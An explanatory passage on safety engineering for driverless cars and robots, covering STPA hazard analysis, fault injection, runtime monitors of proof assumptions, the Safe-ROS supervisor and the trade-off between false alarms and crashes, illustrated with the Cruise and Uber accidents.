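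By this account, each car was following its instructions. The cars relied on the same remote staff, and the power cut was a common cause that made many of them need help at the same time. Suppose 20 staff each answer one request a minute. If five requests arrive each minute, none waits long. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes.

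Tests of a single car at a junction with its traffic lights out would have gone well. To find the problem, engineers need to simulate the whole fleet with a limited number of staff and many traffic lights failing together. If the simulated lights failed independently, the queue for staff would stay short.

### Looking for dangerous commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is a method for finding such hazards during design. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They then take each command in the diagram and ask when it would be dangerous in each of four ways. The table does this for two commands from the accidents:

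| The command is | Emergency braking | Pulling over after a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car hits a pedestrian | Another vehicle hits the stopped car |
| Given | The car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind hits it | The car drags a person underneath it |
| Given too early or too late | The car waits one second for the operator | The car moves before remote staff have seen the scene |
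| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car releases the brakes when an object's label changes | The car halts across a bicycle lane |

Next, the analysts look for reasons each of these might happen. For the dragging, they would ask how the car could fail to know that someone was underneath, which would lead them to the blind area around the laser sensors. They turn the results into new requirements, such as a rule that the car stays still until it has located everyone nearby. Engineers can then check these requirements with the other methods.

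An analyst who asks when pulling over is dangerous can identify the case where someone is under the car without predicting the particular accident with the Nissan, because a person can end up there in many ways. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked the woman through the first collision.

STPA can't prove that its list of hazards is complete. If the diagram leaves out the map, the analysts will probably not ask what happens when the map is wrong. The method also produces no probabilities, so someone has to judge which hazards deserve the most work.

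### Causing faults on purpose

Engineers can deliberately introduce faults during integration tests. Fonseca and colleagues used a program that disturbs the network and the file system, for instance by repeating or dropping messages. For the braking car, engineers might delay the distance report by 0.2 seconds, blank out the radar or change an object's label every half second. The missing error handling in the table-leg robot appeared in one of 500 simulations, but an artificial timeout would have exposed it immediately.

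These tests, like a search for crashes in a simulator, don't show how often a problem will occur. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 50 possible faults, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, before anyone varies the timing. It took at least two faults, a wrong position and a wrong map, to cause the Cruise accident. Engineers can reduce the number of tests by starting with faults that share a cause, such as the sensor errors that rain can produce, and with combinations they have identified as dangerous using STPA.

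### Checking assumptions while the system runs

If engineers can't guarantee an assumption in advance, they can have a program check it during operation. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cruise control program that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating.

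A model checker that allows every combination of these facts has 16 to try at each step. If the modeller assumes that nobody presses the brake and the accelerator together, 12 remain, and the number of input sequences over five steps falls from about 1,049,000 to 249,000. But if the program crashes when both pedals are pressed, the check still succeeds because the model checker never tries that combination, and the fault first appears when a real driver presses both.

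To keep the smaller search without this risk, Ferrando and colleagues write the assumption once and use it to generate both the model checker's model of the surroundings and a monitor that checks the real inputs. If the monitor detects both pedals pressed during testing, the developers correct the assumption and repeat the check. If this happens once the car is in use, the monitor can hand control to a person or a simpler safety system. The proof doesn't cover what happens after the assumption is violated, so that response needs its own verification.

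Ishii used a similar monitor to check whether simulated drives with Autoware meet the conditions of the KeYmaera X proof. Ishii divided the drives into short stretches, each ending when the car reached or missed a target point. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the results were:

| Stretches that | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Met every condition and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
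| Met every condition and missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition and reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The zeros are encouraging, because the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that Autoware reaches the target. The monitor's warnings were also useful, because in both simulators the car missed its target more than 80% of the time when a stretch started correctly but then broke a condition.

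The proof doesn't cover the stretches outside its conditions, which make up 16% of the total in the simple simulator and 23% in the detailed one. With a stricter position tolerance of 5 centimetres, only 44% of stretches in the detailed simulator met every condition. The table also leaves out 7 of the 163 driving tasks in the simple simulator and 19 of the 163 in the detailed one, because planning or control failures left no log to check. Ishii ran the monitor on recordings, so it couldn't have intervened, although Ishii considers it fast enough to run during a drive.

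### A supervisor that shares the faulty sensor

The Autoware monitor gets the car's position and speed from the controller it is checking. If the position is wrong by a metre, the controller can steer to the wrong place while every monitored condition appears to hold. The same problem affects supervisors that can take control.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a supervisor for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate program in the supervisor orders it to stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A relay between the navigation software and the motors replaces every speed command with zero while a stop order is in force. The team checked the supervisor's program with a model checker and used Dafny to check a model of the relay. In a simulator and a laboratory, the robot stopped whenever it detected an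 obstacle within the limit, including obstacles the team moved while the robot was driving.

The supervisor and the navigation software use the same laser sensor and the same computer. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two programs in a final version. Suppose the navigation software fails to avoid one obstacle in 1,000, and a fifth of these failures happen because the laser doesn't detect the obstacle. A supervisor with the same laser can't prevent those failures, so even if its program is perfect, the robot still hits one obstacle in 5,000. A different kind of sensor would help, unless dust or darkness affects both sensors.

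The proved property is also weaker than the original requirement, which is that the robot stops immediately. The model checker can't handle time limits, so the team proved that if the supervisor believes the robot is too close, it *eventually* believes that the robot has stopped. This doesn't show that the robot stops before it touches anything. For example, a robot with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is moving at less than about 0.23 metres per second. The published code also compares the 5 centimetres with the laser reading, which is normally the distance from the sensor. Unless another part of the software corrects for the size of the robot, its body could reach the obstacle first.

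A supervisor can also fail silently. In the verified model, the relay passes on speed commands until a stop order arrives. If the supervisor's program crashes, no order arrives, and the robot keeps driving even if its path is blocked. Engineers commonly address this by having the supervisor send a regular "all clear" signal and stopping the robot when the signal is missing, although this also stops the robot whenever the network is slow.

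### When the safe action is dangerous

Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping doesn't always make the robot safe, since it might stop next to something hazardous. In the driverless-car industry, a "minimal risk condition" is the state a car should reach when it can't continue. Koopman explains that, despite its name, this condition is only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The Cruise car was trying to reach it when it dragged the woman.

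False alarms can make even a good monitor harmful. Suppose a car without a monitor crashes 100 times in a million hours. A monitor detects 90% of these dangers and stops the car in time, but also gives a false alarm every 100 hours. It therefore makes about 10,000 unnecessary stops in a million hours. The total number of crashes depends on how dangerous a sudden stop is:

| Chance that a stop causes a crash | Dangers missed | Crashes caused by stops | Total |
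|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 101 | 111 |

In the last row, the car would be safer without the monitor. Uber had a legitimate reason to worry about false alarms, but it delayed every emergency response, including the correct ones. The company reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms at speeds of up to 25 mph, but this may not hold at the 44 mph of the Tempe crash.

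Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. Many cars may need the same staff at once, as happened during the power cut, so a company that adopts this rule also needs enough staff for its worst day. Engineers can treat the fallback as another component and give it a contract. The contract for pulling over would assume that nobody is under the car, and if the car can't establish this, it should stay where it is. Staying still also requires an assumption, for example that the car is not on a railway crossing.
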